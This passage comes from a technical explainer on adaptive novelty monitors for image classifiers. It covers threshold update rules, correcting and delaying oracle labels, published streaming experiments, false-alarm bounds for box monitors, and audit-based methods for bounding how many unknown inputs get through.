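All of this assumes that s includes the original training images. The wording in both papers supports this, since s counts the examples of the class "collected in X", and X starts as the training data. But "collected" could mean gathered during use, which is how Lukina and colleagues use the word when they define s*. In that case, s is 1 for the first mug the oracle labels, so the factor is 300 and the threshold jumps from 1 to 247. With 150 mugs collected, the factor is 2 and the threshold goes to 2.64, still well past the mug at 1.82. The factor reduces the update only after 300 labels.

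The first reading is more plausible, because a factor of 300 would increase the influence of outliers rather than reduce it. The papers' wording is ambiguous, but the experiment code can show which reading is correct. Lukina and colleagues released code with the 2021 paper, including a script, run_experiments_online.py, that runs all the streaming experiments. A second release accompanies the 2023 paper, but its description in Ecosyste.ms' *into-the-unknown-extended*, a page in an index of open-source software, refers readers to the first release for the 2021 results.

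An implementer can avoid the problem by capping the factor at 1. The cap is worth adding on either reading, since a class with fewer than s* training images would also overshoot. Measuring d again after moving the centres is sensible too. In the four-mug example, adding the odd mug moves the centre from 0.40 to 0.44 on the first neuron. With the old radii, the mug's distance drops from 1.82 to 1.45, so a threshold of 1.82 would be higher than necessary. In a cluster of hundreds of mugs, the centre barely moves, so the difference is negligible.

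### What a higher threshold accepts

Raising the threshold from 1 to 1.041 widens the known region in every direction, so in 40 dimensions its volume grows by a factor of 1.041 to the power of 40, or about 5. With a threshold of 1.82, the volume is about 25 billion times the original. The projection reduces this effect by dropping some directions. With 10 left, raising the threshold to 1.041 increases the volume by about 50%.

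Stretching a box is much more selective than raising the threshold. Moving the one bound that the odd mug violated adds 36% to the box's volume, whether the layer has two neurons or 40, and the monitor then accepts the mug. Raising the threshold to 1.04 makes the region about five times as large in 40 dimensions and still leaves the mug outside. Because all the mug clusters share one threshold, raising it for an unusual travel mug can also enlarge the accepted region around espresso cups.

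One argument for widening the region evenly is that boxes that are too tight on one neuron may well be too tight on others, and the next unusual mug may differ in another way. An even increase allows for deviations on every neuron, while a stretched box allows only for the one the oracle has seen. The air fryer, at distance 6, is also still outside the region when the threshold is 1.82. The harm from a wide threshold depends on where the dangerous inputs lie.

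The rule can only raise a threshold. An update starts with a warning, so d is greater than d* and the change is always positive. Lowering the threshold would require evidence that the monitor had accepted something it should have rejected, and the loop never collects labels for accepted inputs. Retraining the network might return a threshold to 1, because in the pseudocode the program then builds a new monitor, whose thresholds start at 1 by default. But the text mentions setting the threshold to 1 only for the newly learned classes, so it is unclear whether the mug threshold keeps its raised value.

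### Correcting a label

The algorithm assumes the oracle's labels are correct, so it has no step for changing one. Editing the entry in X is only part of the repair, because the wrong label may already have moved centres, raised a threshold and been used to train the network.

Suppose the mug class has 6,000 examples and the odd mug has raised the class's threshold to 1.041. The monitor then warns about the air fryer at distance 6, and a family member mislabels it "mug". The program treats the warning as a false alarm and raises the threshold to 1.289. A genuine mug at distance 1.5 later raises it to 1.300. Somebody notices the mistake the next morning.

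Changing the label in X removes one example from the mugs and adds one to the air fryers, which may be enough to trigger learning of the new class. The mug cluster that contained the air fryer needs a new centre and new radii. The clustering algorithm might also have chosen different groups without the air fryer, so the most reliable repair is to cluster all the mugs again. The other classes' clusters can stay as they are unless the builder also recomputes the projection, in which case any cluster that depends on it needs rebuilding.

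If the object had been a shoe, the shoe clusters might also have needed rebuilding. Lukina and colleagues describe building a class's clusters from all its labelled examples, whereas the earlier box monitor used only those that the network classified correctly. The older practice seems safer for a shoe that the network misclassified as a mug, because the shoe's vector may lie far from those of other shoes, and including it would widen the shoe region.

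The threshold is harder to repair, because each increase depends on the threshold at the time. If the air fryer had never counted as a mug, the mug at 1.5 would have raised the threshold from 1.041 to 1.064. Subtracting the air fryer's contribution of 0.248 from 1.300 gives 1.052, which is too low. The operator can find the correct value by going back to the last threshold before the mistake and reapplying the later false alarms in order. The replay also has to recalculate the monitor's precision, since the corrected label turns a false alarm into a justified warning. With the higher precision, some of the later updates might not have happened.

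For this to work, the program needs a log. For every update, it should record:

- the picture, the prediction, the label, and who gave the label and when
- the version of the network that produced the activation vector
- the distance, the value of s, and the threshold before and after

The source of each label matters because mistakes often come in groups. If the tired family member answered 40 questions that evening, the operator will want to find and check all 40, and perhaps suspend their effect in the meantime. Without names and times in the log, the operator has to either trust every label or check them all. Knowing the source also helps the operator distinguish the original training labels, which someone may have checked carefully, from answers given in a hurry during use.

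Even a perfect log lacks labels for the objects that the monitor wrongly accepted while the mug threshold was too high, and a replay cannot recover them. The problem is worse in a newly learned class, where the factor is 1 and the mislabelled air fryer would have raised the threshold to 6 in a single step. If the program also saves the picture and distance of each accepted input, it can list the ones that fall outside the corrected threshold and send them to the oracle afterwards.

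If the network has already trained on the wrong label, whether to correct it is a separate decision. One bad label among 6,000 mugs probably does little harm, but a few among 300 air fryers could do more. The clean solution is to go back to the version of the copy from before the mistake and retrain it on the corrected data, which also means rebuilding the monitor.

### Labels that arrive late

So far, the oracle has answered each question immediately. Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues assume this in their experiments, but the method does not require it. They say that the program can also send the oracle questions in batches, and that this only delays adaptation.

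That is slightly too optimistic for the threshold rule. Suppose the program has just learned mugs from 300 examples, so the factor is close to 1, and two false alarms are waiting for labels, one at distance 1.82 and one at 1.2. The first label raises the threshold to 1.82. If the program then applies the formula to the second, d − d* is −0.62 and the threshold drops back to 1.2. A rule meant only to raise the threshold has lowered it, and the monitor again rejects the first mug. The program should therefore compare each queued distance with the current threshold and skip the update if the monitor would now accept the input. If the network has changed since the warning, the program must first recompute the distance from the stored picture.

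Delayed answers also produce more questions. If the oracle takes a day to label the mug at 1.82, the robot may pass it ten times and queue ten nearly identical pictures, whereas an immediate label would have prevented the later warnings. Grouping similar pictures would let the oracle answer once, but ten views of one air fryer on one counter shouldn't count as ten independent examples towards the 300. Unanswered warnings also can't be counted in the monitor's precision yet, since nobody knows whether they were justified. If the oracle answers the easy questions first, the measured precision may be misleading until it answers the difficult ones.

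Updates also take time. On a laptop processor, Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues measured average times of 19 to 82 seconds for adapting the monitor, depending on the dataset, and 19 to 360 seconds for retraining the network. Retraining the monitor after the network took from 45 seconds to 41 minutes, the longest being on CIFAR-10, mostly because of a slower form of the projection. They conclude that the system can run in real time, since the total averages milliseconds per input. But the work is done in blocks, so a robot could have to wait as long as 41 minutes for its monitor. For time-critical uses, they propose postponing updates to uncritical phases.

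The simplest arrangement is to keep the old network copy and monitor running while the program prepares new ones, then replace both together, because the old clusters do not fit the new network.

Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues deliberately leave open what the system should do after a warning, so the operator has to decide how the robot behaves while it waits for a label. A household robot can usually leave the object where it is and carry on with something else. A vehicle that detects something unfamiliar on the road may not be able to stop safely, so it needs a fallback such as slowing down or relying on another sensor. The monitor should keep rejecting the input until the label arrives, because a missing label is not evidence that the input belongs to a known class.

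## What the experiments on active monitoring found

In 2021, Lukina and colleagues tested the whole loop by feeding a stream of images to a network that had learned only about half of the classes. The dataset's labels served as the oracle. The 2023 paper reports the same results, including identical run times in seconds, so it describes the same experiment and doesn't confirm the earlier findings. No independent group appears to have published a rerun.

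A rerun is feasible, though, because Lukina and colleagues released their code with the pretrained networks. The code saves intermediate results as CSV files and draws the plots from them.

### Four monitors on the same stream

The experiment used five image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and EMNIST. Pictures arrived in batches of 128, and each experiment ran five times on reshuffled data. Four monitors took turns in the loop:

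- the quantitative monitor, with its distance and adjustable thresholds
- the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues
- a softmax monitor, which warns when the network's top class score is below 0.9
- a random monitor, which flags 5% of inputs (10% on EMNIST) without looking at them

Every monitor had the same query budget, set as a percentage of the dataset. The program rebuilt every monitor after retraining the network, but only the quantitative monitor could adjust between retrainings. Each cell in the table gives the average precision, then the highest number of classes learned, including those known at the start.

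| Dataset | Classes at start | Query budget | Quantitative | Box | Softmax | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 of 10 | 3,000 | 0.81, 10 | 0.60, 10 | 0.71, 10 | 0.48, 6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 of 10 | 3,000 | 0.74, 9 | 0.54, 9 | 0.70, 10 | 0.50, 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 of 10 | 2,500 | 0.75, 10 | 0.61, 10 | 0.53, 10 | 0.41, 10 |
| GTSRB | 22 of 43 | 1,960 | 0.67, 37 | 0.70, 38 | 0.75, 34 | 0.29, 25 |
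| EMNIST | 24 of 47 | 11,280 | 0.81, 42 | 0.71, 47 | 0.69, 47 | 0.39, 47 |

The quantitative monitor had the highest precision on four of the five datasets. On GTSRB it came third, and Lukina and colleagues suggest that once the monitor knows most traffic signs, a new sign can lie quite close to a known one.

### Reading precision against the random monitor

The random monitor does not use the image, so its precision measures how often the network was wrong. On MNIST this was 0.48, mostly because half of the digits were novel when the stream began. The box monitor's precision was 0.60, only a modest improvement. On Fashion-MNIST, the box monitor did barely better than the random one, at 0.54 against 0.50.

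To compare datasets, one can convert each precision to odds (justified warnings per false alarm) and divide by the random monitor's odds. The result estimates how many times as likely the monitor was to flag a wrong prediction as a correct one. On MNIST, the quantitative monitor's odds are 0.81/0.19 = 4.3 and the random monitor's are 0.48/0.52 = 0.92, so the ratio is 4.6. For the boxes, the ratio is 1.6.

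The quantitative monitor's precision was lowest on GTSRB, but the network was wrong only 29% of the time there, and the monitor's ratio is 5.0, slightly better than on MNIST. The ratio is 5.7 for the boxes and 7.3 for the softmax score.

These ratios are rough, because each monitor ran with its own copy of the network. The random monitor's copy learned at most six digits, while the quantitative monitor's copy learned all ten and was probably wrong less often over the whole stream. If that copy was wrong 20% of the time, the quantitative monitor's ratio on MNIST would be 17.

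The ratio matters when novel inputs are rare. If a household robot's network gets one prediction in 100 wrong, a monitor with a ratio of 4.6 would have a precision of about 0.04, and one with a ratio of 17 would have a precision of about 0.15. The published precision of 0.81 comes from a stream in which wrong predictions were very common.

Timing may also have helped the quantitative monitor. It queried the oracle more often early in the stream, when half of the classes were novel and a warning was most likely to be justified. If the published averages pool all the warnings in a run, part of the monitor's lead comes from the timing of its queries.

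### Why random labelling learned all 47 classes

On EMNIST, the quantitative monitor learned 42 of the 47 classes and the random monitor learned all of them. The budget is enough to explain the random monitor's success. An average EMNIST class has 2,400 training pictures. If the stream was about as long as the training set, which the budgets suggest, labelling a random 10% would produce about 240 labels per class, twice the 120 the program needs to learn one.

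On MNIST, the same calculation gives about 300 labels per digit, and the program needs 300 to learn one. Whether a digit reached that threshold before the stream ended therefore depended on chance and small differences in class size, and the random monitor added at most one digit. On CIFAR-10, the program needed only 50 labels per class, and all four monitors learned all ten classes. The number of classes learned depends heavily on the budget and the learning threshold.

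The five EMNIST classes that the quantitative monitor never learned are harder to explain. Most of its labels went to inputs the network had misclassified, yet some classes didn't collect 120 labels. These classes may resemble ones the network already knew, as a handwritten O resembles a zero. If the O's vector lands in the known region for zero, the monitor accepts it and the oracle never labels it, whereas random labelling is as likely to pick an O as any other input.

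The class count also doesn't measure how well the network recognises a class once it has been added. Sasli and Coughlin (2026) tested this in *Anomaly-ranked confirmation slows new-class learning* by hiding one class from a classifier, then adding back a few labelled members. These were chosen either at random or because an anomaly detector ranked them as the most unusual. On noise patterns from the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors, recognition after ten labels was 0.17 lower with the anomaly detector's choices than with random ones. It took about 18 labels chosen by the anomaly detector to match ten random labels. The anomaly detector tended to pick members that the classifier learned easily anyway, so their labels taught the classifier less about the rest of the class.

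Sasli and Coughlin also tested a variant on a mixed stream in which the oracle labels random draws from the detector's alerts. This is closer than labeling the top-ranked inputs to what an active monitor does, which is to send the oracle everything past its threshold. After 20 labels, recognition of the LIGO patterns was 0.66 with random draws and 0.57 with the top-ranked inputs, even though fewer of the randomly drawn labels went to the new class. An active monitor still gets no labels for the members of the new class that it accepts.

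### Fewer queries and less accurate networks

As the quantitative monitor adapted, its query rate fell steadily. It sent the fewest queries on every dataset except GTSRB. Some of the other monitors, especially the softmax monitor, sent more queries as the stream went on. Lukina and colleagues suspect that the network has lower confidence in classes it has just learned from a few examples.

The query rate can fall because the network has learned the new classes, which is the desired result. It can also fall because the quantitative monitor raises its thresholds after false alarms, which makes it send fewer queries, including about inputs from new classes. The streaming results can't distinguish between these explanations.

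The adapted networks were less accurate than networks trained on every class from the start. The gap was small on MNIST (0.97 against 0.99) and GTSRB (0.87 against 0.88), wider on Fashion-MNIST (0.79 against 0.91) and EMNIST (0.71 against 0.86), and widest on CIFAR-10 (0.54 against 0.79). The original CIFAR-10 network scored 0.83 on its own five classes, so it could get at most about 0.42 on all ten. Adaptation therefore helped, but the adapted CIFAR-10 network was still wrong almost half the time, which makes it a poor basis for action.

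On GTSRB, the network's average accuracy came within a percentage point of full training, although it had learned at most 37 of the 43 signs. The missing signs were probably rare ones, which hardly affect the average.

The main practical obstacle to a rerun is the time needed to rebuild the CIFAR-10 monitor, which was 2,477 seconds on average. If each of the five novel classes triggers its own rebuild, rebuilding takes almost three and a half hours per run. MNIST is a better starting point because a rebuild there took 59 seconds.

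Lukina and colleagues also switched off parts of the quantitative monitor, but only on MNIST. Precision was better with a moving threshold than with a fixed one, and better with the projection than without it. The threshold's starting value also mattered. The result for the moving threshold is hard to interpret because a higher threshold can remove false alarms while letting through more novel digits, and precision measures only the first effect.

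### The misses do not appear

Precision counts only the inputs that a monitor flags, so it doesn't measure how many errors the monitor misses. On MNIST, the random monitor accepts 95% of all inputs and so misses 95% of the network's errors, but neither its precision nor its class count shows this. The other three monitors surely missed fewer, but the streaming results don't include how many. Lukina and colleagues report detection and false-alarm rates only for their separate offline test of retraining.

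A monitor that always warned would learn new classes fastest, while one that seldom warns may miss novel inputs and learn more slowly. The paper discusses this trade-off and argues for a low false-alarm rate, which is reasonable when the oracle's time is scarce. It is harder to defend when missing a novel input causes damage, such as when a robot puts an air fryer in the dishwasher with the mugs.

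### Newer streaming tests

Two experiments from 2026 fill some of these gaps, although neither repeats the original. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CHILD*, streamed four sets of medical images and allowed labels for 5% of the images. Their program requests labels for images near the boundary between known and unknown, saves the features of the labelled images, and adjusts each later image's score by its similarity to the saved ones. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the detector they started from wrongly accepted 72.6% of unknown images on average, and theirs accepted 60.3%.

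Most of that improvement came from how the program used the labels, rather than from how it chose which images to label, which is consistent with the random monitor's good results on EMNIST. With random choices and the same adjustment of scores, the detector accepted 62.5% of unknown images. On one of the four datasets, random choices did better, with 17.9% of unknown images accepted against 22.4%. These figures don't show how a live monitor would perform, because setting a threshold to accept exactly 95% of known images requires knowing which images are known.

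*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adaptation by comparing a monitor that keeps learning with a frozen version of the same monitor. The monitor reads the hidden features of a program that controls a robot arm and predicts whether the current attempt will fail. After each attempt, the adapting version receives a label for whether the attempt succeeded and refits only its last layer. Because every attempt is labeled, it also learns from failures it did not warn of.

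Jadhav and colleagues scored each monitor by how often it ranked a failed attempt above a successful one at the same task, where 0.5 is chance. They replayed 434 recorded runs of real robots, switching the task or the controller without giving the monitor any signal of the change. After the switch, the frozen monitor scored 0.54 and the adaptive one 0.66. Before the switch, however, the adaptive monitor did worse, scoring 0.56 against the frozen monitor's 0.62. In simulation, the adaptive monitor did better on four of five test suites, with gains of 0.02 to 0.05.

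### A checklist for testing an adaptive monitor

Each gap in the 2021 design suggests a test, and most of them need only a different stream or a different measurement.

1. Measure the miss rate over time. For every 1,000 inputs, divide the wrong predictions that the monitor accepted by all the wrong predictions, separately for known and novel classes. A benchmark already contains the labels for this, while a live system would need audits. If queries fall and misses stay level, the system has probably learned something. If queries fall and misses rise, the monitor has merely become more permissive. One average for the whole stream isn't enough, since *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) derives conditions under which detectors that adapt without labels deteriorate abruptly.

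2. Make some novel classes rare and others late. In the 2021 stream, all the novel classes were present from the start and spread evenly. A tester should hold one class back until the thresholds have risen, and limit another to 1% of the inputs. At that rate, a class that needs 300 labels can't be learned in fewer than 30,000 inputs, so the misses in the meantime matter more than the final class count. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (2026) includes streams where a novel class makes up as little as 5% of inputs. The industrial stream of Risca, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus*, is much sparser, with three anomalous episodes in 260,000 events. By contrast, *ASAT* (2025), another method that learns from human feedback, assumes a fixed mix of known and unknown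 inputs, which rules out late arrivals.

3. Give the oracle some wrong answers and some delays. The 2021 oracle was instant and always right, and both Ye and colleagues and Sasli and Coughlin also used benchmark labels in place of experts. A tester could change 2% of the labels, first spread evenly and then bunched together as if one tired person had given them. The most revealing mistake is to label a novel object with the class that the network predicted, as with the air fryer mislabelled "mug". After the tester corrects the labels, the miss rate should return to its earlier level.

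4. Let the rivals adapt too. The box monitor should enlarge its boxes after false alarms, using the same labels and the same trigger, and the softmax monitor should have an adjustable cut-off. A quantitative monitor with fixed thresholds belongs in the comparison as well. Otherwise, a better score could come from the distance, from the updates or from both. The tester should compare the monitors' misses after equal numbers of labels, since a monitor can improve its precision by warning less.

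5. Include a long stretch in which nothing changes. Jadhav and colleagues found the cost of learning only because they also scored the monitors before the first switch. For a classifier, this means a stream of known classes only, long enough to show whether the thresholds settle or keep rising.

6. Keep the stream separate from the training data. Lukina and colleagues don't say whether the stream reused pictures on which they had trained the first network. A network usually handles familiar pictures better than new ones, so any overlap would make false alarms look rarer than they would be in use. The released code should settle the question for the 2021 experiment.

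## Deciding how often to ask for a label

The loop of Lukina and colleagues queries the oracle about every warning. The query rate fell in their experiments as the monitor adapted, but anyone giving a family a robot needs to predict how often it will ask for a label and know what the answers will leave out. The number of justified warnings depends on how often something new appears in the stream, such as an air fryer the family has just bought. False alarms depend on the monitor, and for a tight box a short counting argument bounds their number.

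### How many false alarms a tight box raises

The earlier estimate for 84 neurons and 1,000 images, a false-alarm rate below 17%, is one case of a general bound. Suppose a monitor over d neurons keeps one tight box around the vectors of n correctly classified mugs, and another correctly classified mug arrives from the same source. "The same source" means that the n + 1 vectors are exchangeable, so every order of arrival was equally likely. The newest mug then has a chance of at most 1/(n + 1) of breaking any one of the box's 2d bounds. Therefore

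P(false alarm) ≤ 2d / (n + 1)

With 40 neurons and 6,000 mugs, the bound is 1.3%. With 256 neurons and 5,000 mugs, it is 10%, and a real monitor can come close to that. If the neurons varied independently and never gave two mugs the same value, the rate would be about 9.7%. For ReLU neurons, the bound halves once every neuron has been off for at least two mugs, because their lowest possible output is zero and so no mug can set a record low.

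Updating the box after each false alarm lowers the rate further. If the oracle confirms each one and the monitor stretches the box just far enough to include it, the box is always the tight box around every mug so far. This includes accepted mugs that nobody labelled, because they were already inside the box and would not have changed it. The bound on the rate therefore keeps falling as n grows. Over the next 6,000 mugs, the expected number of false alarms is at most 80 × (1/6,001 + … + 1/12,000), which is about 80 × ln 2, or 55, compared with a bound of 80 for a box that nobody updates. Over 60,000 mugs instead of 6,000, the bounds are 192 and 800, because the total grows logarithmically with the length of the stream for the updated box and proportionally for the fixed one.

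The argument assumes that training pictures are exchangeable with new ones, which they probably aren't, because the CIFAR-10 networks were much less accurate on new pictures. A builder can partly fix this by drawing the box around pictures that the network did not train on. Pictures from a kitchen with different lighting still violate the assumption, at least until enough mugs from that kitchen have expanded the box. If the builder uses several boxes per class and fixes the rule for sorting vectors into them beforehand, the bound is multiplied by the number of boxes.

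### The same box in learning theory

Learning theorists have studied the tight box as a case of the *closure algorithm*, which returns the smallest region of a permitted shape that contains all the positive examples. The algorithm works when the overlap of any two permitted shapes is also a permitted shape, as with boxes. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) notes that negative examples don't affect the result, so labelling a hundred air fryers would not change the mug box.

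*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) proves that, with probability 1 − δ, the closure algorithm's error after m random examples is at most of order (v + ln(1/δ))/m. The VC dimension, v, is the largest number of points that the shapes can separate in every possible way. For boxes over d neurons, it is 2d. General bounds for learners that fit their data have an extra factor of about ln(m/v). Hanneke removes this factor using the fact that the closure algorithm's region of error can only shrink as examples arrive. The average error is then of order v/m, the same form as 2d/(n + 1).

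*When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (Johny, 2026) bounds the average error by (21v + 34)/n, which is 29% for the box with 40 neurons and 6,000 mugs. Counting the box's bounds directly gives a figure about 20 times smaller, so an operator should use the count instead of the formula's constants, and use the theory to check the count's form.

Johny's preprint is more useful on a different problem. The labelled mugs aren't a random sample, because the monitor selected them for being odd. Johny proves that this doesn't harm the closure algorithm, since correctly labelled additions can only shrink its region of error, even if an adversary chooses them after seeing all the other data. Even correctly labelled additions can make some other learners worse, and in the hardest cases they raise the achievable error by a logarithmic factor. The quantitative monitor doesn't have the closure algorithm's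 protection. In the earlier four-mug example, adding a fifth mug and recomputing the average pushed one of the original mugs out of the accepted region, so the bound of 2d/(n + 1) doesn't carry over to this monitor.

All of this theory assumes that the true mug region is a box containing only mugs. The tight box then lies inside the true one and accepts only mugs, so its only possible errors are false alarms. This assumption isn't guaranteed to hold in a hidden layer. It fails if an air fryer's vector lands among the mugs, and the theorems can't be used to predict how often that happens.

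### Auditing what the monitor accepts

We can't calculate the missing number from labels on warnings either. Suppose the network gives the same warnings in two kitchens, and the oracle gives the same answers. In the first kitchen, the network identifies every accepted object correctly, while in the second, one accepted object in 50 is a novel object that it mistook for a mug. Any formula that uses only the labelled warnings gives the same value for both kitchens.

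An *audit* estimates how many misses are among the inputs the program accepts. The program picks accepted inputs at random, each with probability p, and asks the oracle about them as well. It counts each miss it finds this way as 1/p misses, which is 50 if p is 0.02. The count is right on average because each miss has probability p of adding 1/p and otherwise adds nothing.

The estimated number of misses can be far off on any one occasion, though. Suppose the monitor accepts 10,000 inputs, 20 of them misses, and each is audited with probability p = 0.02. There is a 67% chance that the audits find none of the 20, which makes the estimate zero. If they find one, the estimate is 50. If m random audits find no misses, we can say with 95% confidence only that at most about 3/m of the accepted inputs were wrong. Getting that bound below 1% takes 299 audits without a miss.

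That percentage is a share of the *accepted* inputs. Safety targets more often concern the share of *unknown* inputs that get through. If 100 of the 10,000 inputs are unknown and the monitor accepts 20 of those, only about 0.2% of the accepted inputs are wrong, but the monitor has missed 20% of the unknown inputs.

### Loosening the threshold only on evidence

Vishwakarma and colleagues build a whole method on audits, and it runs in the opposite direction to the threshold rule of Lukina and colleagues. That rule starts with a monitor that accepts most familiar inputs and loosens it after false alarms. The 2024 method starts by accepting nothing. It works with any score that is higher for more familiar inputs (the quantitative monitor's distance with a minus sign would do), and it accepts an input whose score clears a bar:

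1. At the start the bar is infinitely high, so the oracle labels everything.
2. Later, the oracle labels every input that fails to clear the bar, and each input that clears it with probability p.
3. For every candidate bar, the program estimates the share of unknown inputs that would clear it, giving the audited ones a weight of 1/p.
4. It adds a safety margin to each estimate and chooses the lowest bar for which the sum stays within the target, such as 5%.

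Step 4 does not use the estimates of the known inputs. With a lower bar, the program accepts more known inputs and asks for fewer labels, so it sets the bar as low as the evidence about unknown inputs permits.

The margin is

√( (3c/N) × [ 2 ln ln(3cN/2) + ln(2L/δ) ] )

where N is the number of unknown inputs labelled so far, L is the number of candidate bars, and δ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails. The term with L pays for choosing among many bars on the same data, and the double logarithm pays for looking again after every input instead of once. The factor c is 1 − β + β/p², where β is the share of the labelled unknown inputs that came from audits. It equals 1 before any audits and grows when a few heavily weighted audits carry much of the estimate. At a miss rate of 5%, c is about 1.25 if p is 0.2 and about 3.6 if p is 0.02, so rare audits nearly quadruple the number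 of unknown inputs needed for the same margin.

Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of unknown inputs accepted stays within the target from a certain point on. The theorem assumes that inputs arrive independently from an unchanging mixture, that the scores have thin tails, and that the score function stays fixed. It applies only once N reaches 173 × ln(8/δ) in the unaudited opening phase, or about 880 for δ = 5%. The guarantee still holds if unknown inputs become more or less common or if the known inputs change, but a new kind of unknown input undermines it. Kitchen routine also undermines it, because 30 views of one air fryer are far from independent.

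The method guards against unknown inputs but not against known objects that the network misclassifies. The argument doesn't seem to require this restriction. If we replace "unknown" with "wrongly classified" throughout, the same estimate covers errors such as classifying a shoe as a book, as long as nobody retrains the network in the meantime.

A mistake in the published estimator makes it overstate the miss rate, which is the safer direction. It divides the weighted misses by the number of unknown inputs identified so far, but that number leaves out unknown inputs that the program accepted and didn't audit. If the program accepts 20 of 100 unknown inputs and audits each accepted input with probability p = 0.2, the audits find about four misses, which are weighted to count as 20. The estimate is then 20/84, or 24%, but the true rate is 20%. *ASAT*, the follow-up by the same research group,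 also weights the denominator, which gives 20/100.

### What the guarantee costs

With a target of 5%, 1,000 candidate bars, a failure probability of 5% and no audits yet (so c is 1), the opening phase takes at least about 19,100 labels. The theorem allots half of the failure probability to the margin, which makes the last logarithm ln(80,000), or 11.3, and the margin drops to 5% when N is about 19,100. At that point the program can accept something only if some candidate bar has let through none of the 19,100. To use a bar with an estimated miss rate of 2.5%, the margin must also shrink to 2.5%, which takes about 78,000 labels.

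The oracle has to label every input during the opening phase, which lasts until about 19,200 unknown inputs have arrived. That takes about 96,000 inputs if one in five is unknown, and 1.9 million if one in 100 is.

N is this large mostly because the guarantee covers every bar at every moment. An operator who fixes a single bar in advance and tests it once needs only 59 independent unknown inputs. If the monitor rejects them all, the miss rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. A cruder one-time bound that, like the margin above, ignores how rare misses are would require about 600. The remaining factor of about 30 comes from the broader guarantee and from generous constants in the proof. Cutting the list of candidate bars from 1,000 to 20 only lowers N to about 14,400.

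*ASAT* also retrains the score function on the unknown inputs found during use, and its proven margin has to cover every function it deploys. With the settings above and a single function, N rises to about 32,800. The proof covers only a "calibration-safe" variant, which evaluates each new function solely on inputs that arrived after it was trained. In the experiments, a new function was trained after every 100 to 1,000 labelled unknown inputs. At the proven rate, more than 30 newer functions would be trained before each one could be cleared.

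### What the experiments used and found

Neither set of experiments used the proven margin. Vishwakarma and colleagues replaced it with

0.5 × √( (c/N) × [ ln ln(0.75cN) + ln(1/δ) ] )

and set δ and p to 0.2. The number of candidate bars has disappeared from the formula. They chose the constants by simulating a fair coin over 10,000 tosses and keeping the average failure rate below 5%, which is weaker than requiring that failures be rare over a whole run. (Their appendix gives a search range of 1.5 to 4.75 for the constant that they then set to 0.75.)

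In simulations with bell-curve scores, the program began to accept inputs after 1,770 arrivals when 20% of them were unknown, and after 14,167 when 2.5% were. Both figures correspond to about 354 unknown inputs, which is roughly a fiftieth of what the proven margin would require with 1,000 bars and fewer than the 638 at which the theorem begins to apply for this δ. The results are evidence that a looser rule works on these streams, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

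With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the adaptive method accepted less than 5% of unknown inputs, while a fixed threshold went far over that limit. An adaptive threshold with no safety margin also exceeded 5%, though it improved as more labels came in. *ASAT*, with a slightly larger constant, also stayed below 5%. When both methods started with the same score, retraining the score raised the share of known inputs accepted by over 40% towards the end of the stream.

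*ASAT* includes a test on simulated scores that shows what a stricter target costs. Each run had 100,000 inputs, a fifth of them unknown.

| Target for unknown inputs accepted | Inputs before the first acceptance | Known inputs accepted at the end | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66,004 | 50% | 71% |
| 5% | 2,534 | 87% | 89% |
| 10% | 672 | 94% | 94% |
| 20% | 209 | 98% | 98% |

Moving from 5% to 1% multiplies the wait by 26, close to the factor of 25 that a margin shrinking with √N predicts.

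The audit rate had little effect on performance. With a target of 5%, auditing 40% of accepted inputs required 59,535 labels, and auditing 5% required 36,235. The miss rate was about 4% in both cases, and the system audited at 5% accepted 0.7 percentage points fewer known inputs. Even at the lower rate, the oracle labelled more than a third of the stream, mostly because a fifth of it was unknown to begin with.

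Vishwakarma and colleagues also ran experiments in which the unknown inputs changed halfway through. In one simulation, they moved the unknown inputs' average score from −6 to −5, a quarter of a standard deviation closer to the known ones. A threshold that accepted exactly 5% of unknown inputs before the change accepts about 8% after it. Data from before the change then skews the estimate for a long time, so they tried using only the latest 5,000 or 10,000 unknown inputs. With smaller windows, the estimate adjusted faster, but the margin stayed wide, so the program accepted fewer known inputs. They also tested a restart, which throws away the window and goes back to asking for a label on every input once the estimate *minus* the margin exceeds the target. With the proven margin and the settings above, a window of 5,000 would keep the margin near 10%, and the program would never accept anything.

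*ASAT* exceeded the target when easily recognised unknown inputs were replaced by ones that resembled the known data, but not when the order was reversed. Its violations were at first larger than those of the method with a fixed score, presumably because it had specialised in the old kind of unknown input. The reported figures may understate these violations because *ASAT* averages over the last 50,000 inputs, which the paper describes as more optimistic. If the true miss rate jumped from 4% to 30%, the average would be only 6.6% after 5,000 more inputs.

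### When the budget does not cover every warning

If there are more warnings than a family will answer questions about, the simplest remedy is to ask for labels on a random share of them and record the probability that each was chosen. Weighting each label by the inverse of that probability, as in an audit, keeps the estimates of precision and misses usable. The robot continues to reject objects that nobody has labelled.

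*Selective sampling* tries to skip only the labels that earlier labels already determine. The classic version keeps track of every classifier in some family that fits all the labels so far, and asks for a label only when two of them disagree about the new input. Hanneke analyses it under the name CAL, after its inventors Cohn, Atlas and Ladner. Lukina and colleagues say their own loop follows the spirit of this method, and for boxes the two are closely similar. Every box that contains the known mugs also contains everything in the tight box around them, so CAL never asks about an accepted input. As long as all the labels are mugs, it asks about every other input, which is the same as asking on every warning.

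Once an air fryer has been labelled, the monitor can skip some questions. In the two-neuron example, the mugs span 0.30 to 0.52 on the first neuron and 0.45 to 0.51 on the second, and the air fryer is at (0.45, 0.30). Suppose a new object is at (0.45, 0.25). Any box that contains the mugs and this object also contains the air fryer. So if the true mug region is a box, the object can't be a mug, and the monitor doesn't need to ask whether it is one.

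With 40 neurons this seldom works. If the air fryer breaks 15 bounds, a new object must break the same 15 by at least as much for this to work. If each comparison were an independent coin flip, that would happen about once in 33,000 cases. Hanneke's general limit on the number of questions CAL asks also fails here, because it depends on a property of the family called the star number. This is infinite for boxes, since any one of arbitrarily many scattered objects could be the only mug among them. The 2d/(n + 1) limit still holds for false alarms, but each unknown object may require a question.

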